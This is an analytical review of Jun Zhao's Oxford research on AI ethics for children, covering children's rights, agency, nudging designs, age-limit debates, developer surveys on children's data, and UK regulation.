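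Oxford CCAI concludes that teaching AI ethics to 9- to 11-year-olds is feasible. This is a fair conclusion for this club, but all six children had chosen to come and were already interested in technology, and they had two or three adults to help them. A teacher with a class of 30 would have a harder job. The instructors also learned some practical lessons, such as having children act out the stories when long passages of text bored them.

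Oxford CCAI's review of 2025 gives no results from CHAILD's study of generative AI, but it mentions a visit by 40 young people to Trinity College in December, which received "strong, positive feedback". For 2026, the team planned to hold co-design sessions with children and young people and to work on measures for judging AI models from a child's point of view. Computing at School's *AI and Agency* (2026) advertised a 45-minute online session on 13 July 2026, in which Vizgirda would share examples, resources and questions from CHAILD with teachers and ask what these meant for their pupils.

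## What do children's rights require of AI systems, on Zhao's account?

KOALA Hero and its data cards help families deal with systems that other people have designed. Zhao and her colleagues have also asked what those designers owe children. They start from children's rights, and their most disputed claim is that fairness, transparency and accountability do little for a child who has no agency.

### Principles on paper and systems in practice

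In *Informing Age-Appropriate AI* (2022), Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared what official guidance requires of AI with how researchers build it for children. They chose six guidance documents. Three covered AI in general and contained little about children: the EU's proposed AI Act, a White House memorandum and a guide from the Alan Turing Institute. The other three focused on children: UNICEF's draft guidance on AI, the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code (the "Children's Code") and a 2021 United Nations statement on children's rights online. The ten principles the team drew from these documents include fairness, privacy, safety and meeting children's developmental needs.

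The team then searched two large libraries of computing research and narrowed 1,897 results to 188 papers that described and evaluated an AI system for children. Only 84 covered any of the ten principles, and most of these focused on the most pressing issue in their field. Papers on medical diagnosis focused on safety and rarely addressed privacy, although 93% of them used personal data.

This count may be generous, because a diagnosis paper counted as addressing safety if it measured the accuracy of its results, and 35 of the 42 papers in that group did nothing more. The paper is also inconsistent about how many papers addressed no principle, giving 55% in its count but 64% in its discussion. Since 64% is also the share of papers that did not test their system with users, the team may have confused the two figures.

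The review is a better guide to research than to the products children use. Only seven of the 188 papers covered personalised entertainment, which Wang and colleagues thought might be the most common use of AI on the market.

In *Challenges and opportunities in translating ethical AI principles into practice for children* (2024), Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked why the principles are hard to apply. The University of Oxford's press release, *AI ethics are ignoring children, say Oxford researchers*, names Zhao as lead author, but according to the paper's own note, Wang conceived and wrote it, and Zhao and two others gave feedback.

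They identified four problems:

- Guidelines treat everyone under 18 as one group. In many of them, "socially vulnerable groups" could replace "children" without much change to the meaning.
- Guidelines rarely mention parents, or assume that parents know more about technology than their children. They offer little help with decisions that a parent and child should make together.
- Developers measure what is easy to count. They can report how accurately a filter identifies unsuitable videos, but not whether it supports a child's development.
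- Specialists in law, psychology, education and computing work on similar problems in different vocabularies.

The paper overstates the evidence on measurement. It claims that almost all of the 188 systems in the earlier review relied only on technical evaluation, but that review found user studies in 68 of them.

Wang and colleagues recommend involving children, parents and teachers in design, giving developers direct support, creating legal and professional accountability specific to children, and working across disciplines. These recommendations are sensible, but a regulator could not enforce them as written. A rule that companies must involve children, for example, would have to specify which children, at what stage, and what happens when the company disagrees with them.

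### The rights at stake

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty, covers everyone under 18. The 2024 paper is built around four principles that the treaty's committee applied to digital life in its 2021 statement, General Comment 25.

One principle is non-discrimination, which is at stake if a reading app understands some children's accents better than others. Another is the child's best interests. A video app that keeps a child up late to show more adverts puts the company's interests ahead of the child's. The right to life and development covers protection from violent or exploitative material and the effects of technology on how a child grows up. Children also have a right to express their views and have adults take them seriously, including when adults design digital services and make policy.

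The Convention requires adults to give a child's views weight according to the child's age and maturity, but it does not give children the final say. Parents may guide the child in line with the child's "evolving capacities", which General Comment 25 describes as a gradual process of gaining competence, understanding and agency. The Convention therefore supports both protection and participation, but it does not specify how much of each a nine-year-old needs. It binds governments, not companies, so it applies to app developers only through national law.

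### Zhao's case for agency

Zhao's 2026 article on autonomy and agency begins with four kinds of risk. AI systems can treat children unfairly, for example when biased data influences a decision about social care or education. They can produce or recommend harmful content. They can build profiles that predict and influence what a child does. They can also encourage attachment, through habit-forming features or by seeming human. This last risk is well outside KOALA's original subject, since a child could become attached to a chatbot that sent no data to advertisers. Zhao argues that in each case children have little power to understand the system, challenge it or get help.

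Zhao then argues that protection is essential but not enough. A filter may block a harmful video, but it gives the child no practice in judging the next one. She worries that very restrictive designs leave children less able to regulate themselves and recover from problems. Oxford CCAI's *Design for children's agency* warns more strongly that restricting children without equipping them to recognise manipulation risks "dehumanising" them.

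Zhao then argues that agency should be the foundation of other ethical principles, not an optional addition, because they depend on it. In her words, "A child cannot demand fairness from an AI system they cannot interrogate." An explanation of why a video appeared is useful only to a child who can understand it and has the confidence to use it. Accountability likewise requires somebody to ask questions.

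She draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura, who stressed that people act through others and with others, as well as alone. Suppose Maya is now 14 and her feed has filled with dieting videos.

| Kind of agency | Meaning | What Maya might do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | She acts for herself | Mark the videos as unwanted and reset her recommendations |
| Proxy | Someone with more power or expertise acts for her | Ask her mother to complain to the platform |
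| Co-agency | Others support her ability to act | Go through the settings with an older cousin, then choose |
| Collective | A group pursues a shared goal | Join classmates in asking the platform to change its feed |

Zhao argues that most design research has dealt with personal agency and neglected other kinds. Because teenagers care about what their friends think, she suggests that platforms could replace "likes" with responses such as "I relate". She also suggests making it easier for teenagers to ask for help, while leaving them to decide whether to do so. The article does not test these proposals.

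### Designing for agency

Zhao refers to the group's earlier review, *12 Ways to Empower* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), for ways to support agency. The review analysed 68 papers on designs that support children's digital autonomy and sorted the designs into 12 mechanisms under five headings. Zhao's article attributes only four of these headings to the review. It seems to rename "decomposing" as contextualisation, and it omits "digital playground", which covers activities such as programming a physical toy.

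Contextualisation puts an abstract idea into a familiar setting, as the Bertie stories did. One game in the review compared protecting personal data to defending a village from thieves. In one example of scaffolding, a child who met a targeted advert had to think about why it had appeared before seeing an explanation of tracking. Peer support lets children learn from one another, for instance by rewarding whoever writes the most critical comment on a food advert. Nudging presents choices in a way that makes people more likely to pick one of them. A planning tool showed a happy panda when a child kept to the plan and a sad one when the child did not.

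There is little evidence that these designs build lasting autonomy. Most of the studies were short, and Wang and colleagues doubted whether nudges lead to good habits. Children also had little say in many of the designs. In 33 of the 68 papers they only tested a prototype, and in 13 they had no part in the design.

Nudging is also hard to reconcile with children's agency. Autoplay is a default that keeps children watching, and they may be just as unaware of a well-meant default. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want children to think about an issue instead of "being nudged without even realising it". By the definition they use, a nudge does not forbid any option, yet one of their examples is a video player that locked children out when their planned viewing time ended. This restriction can still support autonomy if the child made the plan freely, but it is ordinary control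 if a parent or company set the limit. Ganapini (2023), in *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children*, argues that even nudges meant to help children need constant review, and counts children's agency to form their own views among the interests at stake.

### Does fairness depend on a child's agency?

Adults secure many protections for children who cannot demand them. Regulators, for example, set safety standards for babies' car seats. Similarly, an auditor could discover that a school's marking software gives lower grades to pupils from one ethnic group and make the school stop using it. Grading would then be fairer even if no pupil had ever questioned the software.

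Zhao's idea of proxy agency offers a possible answer, because the auditor acts for the pupils. But if every adult who protects a child counts as exercising the child's agency, then protection is itself a form of agency and cannot be said to lack it. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that children notice problems adults miss, so a system is likely to be fairer if they can question it and somebody has to answer them. The KOALA Hero trial gives this claim some support, since the children often knew more about their favourite apps than their parents did.

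The meaning of "agency" is another difficulty. *Agency in child–AI interaction* (2026), the review led by Voysey at Zhao's lab, covers 25 recent studies and finds that researchers rarely define agency explicitly. Some treat it as something children already have, others as something they develop. If a ten-year-old already has agency, an app should generally respect the child's choice to turn off a filter, but if agency is still developing, the app might reasonably keep the filter on and explain why.

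Zhao accepts that children may not have the same agency as adults, and she wants a clearer framework that neither overprotects them nor assumes they have an adult's capacities. Her article does not say how a designer should judge what a particular child can handle. Until the framework exists, two companies could make opposite choices about the filter and both claim to support agency.

### The case for stricter protection

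In Oxford CCAI's *Dr. Zhao discusses agency by design with industrial leaders*, Zhao answers people who put protection first by comparing the issue to crossing roads, which adults teach children to do step by step until they can manage alone, rather than stopping them from doing it.

The comparison with road safety works for children who are ready to learn, but adults also stop three-year-olds from crossing alone, set speed limits and punish dangerous drivers. Unlike a road, a recommendation system may do something close to studying each child to find out what will bring them back. The comparison therefore supports stricter rules for companies as well as lessons for children.

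Supporters of age limits can also point to the weakness of the alternatives. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI. For most risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards; they had built few and evaluated fewer. The review cites a 2025 test in which even the best moderation system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and generative AI. A parent could reasonably prefer to keep a child away from AI until somebody shows that the safeguards work. Even *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (2025), which favours giving teenagers more autonomy, accepts that they manage online risks less well than adults unless they have guidance.

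The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a prominent advocate of keeping under-16s off social media, adds that a child who is the only one to leave a platform may lose touch with classmates, while a limit that applies to everyone removes much of that risk. This is a serious challenge to an approach based on personal choice. Zhao recognises the same pressure in her emphasis on peers and groups, but her suggested design changes would leave teenagers on the platform.

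Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *Children Are Not the Enemy*. They describe Australia's restrictions on social media for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025, and a Brazilian law that since March 2026 has required under-16s' accounts to be linked to a guardian. They accept that such measures may reduce some harms, but argue that the measures leave the platforms' design unchanged and can cut children off from friends. One of their examples is Mats Steen, a Norwegian with muscular dystrophy, who found a community in the online game World of Warcraft when his illness made it hard to find one elsewhere.

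They also argue that age limits move responsibility away from platforms. This is less convincing for Australia, where the law penalises platforms, not children or parents. But a platform could obey that law and still give a 16-year-old the same feed as before. A country could adopt both an age limit and Zhao's proposals, since the first sets when children can start using a system and the second concern how it is designed.

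### Developers, companies and the law

Children can have more agency only if somebody builds systems that allow it. Zhao told the University of Oxford that "a substantial proportion of such burdens falls on parents and children". The group's work with developers helps explain why.

For *Money makes the world go around* (2021), Ekambaranathan, Zhao and Van Kleek emailed 11,000 developers of family, educational and parental control apps in 2019, received 134 survey responses and interviewed 20 developers. Of the survey respondents, 90% thought it unethical to sell children's data, even to keep a business going. One developer had turned down about ten companies that each offered $100 to $400 a month to add their tracking code.

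About 95% also said they did not share data with third parties. But 63% used other companies' code in their apps, and 59% used Google Analytics, which sends Google information about how people use an app. Many developers therefore either did not know what their apps sent or did not think of it as sharing. One interviewee learned only later that the tool handling purchases in his app collected personal data. Only 6% of respondents read the terms and privacy policies when choosing such code.

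Developers also found it hard to sell ad-free apps when competitors gave theirs away. Eleven of the 20 interviewees could not find suitable design guidelines, and the same number fell back on Google's rules for children's apps. As the team read them, those rules required developers to disclose the personal data they collected, whereas the Children's Code required them to collect as little as possible. A developer could therefore follow Google's rules and still fall short of the Code. The survey's response rate was about 1%, so it probably attracted developers who cared more than most about privacy, which makes the gap between their values and their apps more striking.

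The team asked for concrete advice on which outside code to use, and for tools that show what that code does. A later study, *Navigating the Data Avalanche*, presented one such tool, DataAvalanche.io. The 12 developers interviewed mostly welcomed the information but still found it hard to switch to privacy-friendly alternatives. Information alone does not give a small company another way to earn money, which is a reason to place duties on the large firms that supply the code and run the app stores. The 5Rights Foundation (2025) takes a similar view in its design code for AI and children, criticising a technology sector that has grown with little oversight and no liability.

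UK law already requires some of what the group wants. Under the Children's Code, online services that children are likely to use must keep location tracking and profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to, and they must not nudge children into giving up privacy. The regulator can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying data protection law. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has also required platforms to protect children from material such as encouragement of suicide or eating disorders, including in their recommendations. Ramokapane and colleagues note that Britain has also tightened age checks and debated age limits.

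These laws allow children some agency. In its codes under the Act, the regulator Ofcom expects certain large platforms to let children signal that they do not want a recommended type of content. Zhao's argument would also require companies to show that their products help children develop judgement and that children helped design them, neither of which the laws require.

The group has taken part in making policy, but its influence is harder to establish. The Online Safety Act covers the systems that select content, as Zhao and Wang urged in their 2022 evidence, but children's charities had campaigned for the same thing. On the web page *ai for children*, Zhao notes that the group's findings correlate with UNICEF's policy guidance. Some agreement was inevitable, because the 2022 review drew its principles from six documents, including UNICEF's draft.

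That review also called for a code on age-appropriate AI, and 5Rights published one three years later. The charity may have influenced the review rather than the reverse, since the review relied on the Children's Code, and the charity's founder, Beeban Kidron, had led the campaign for that code. The Ethical Design programme tries to reach companies directly, but it has not yet reported a product that changed because of its workshop for designers.
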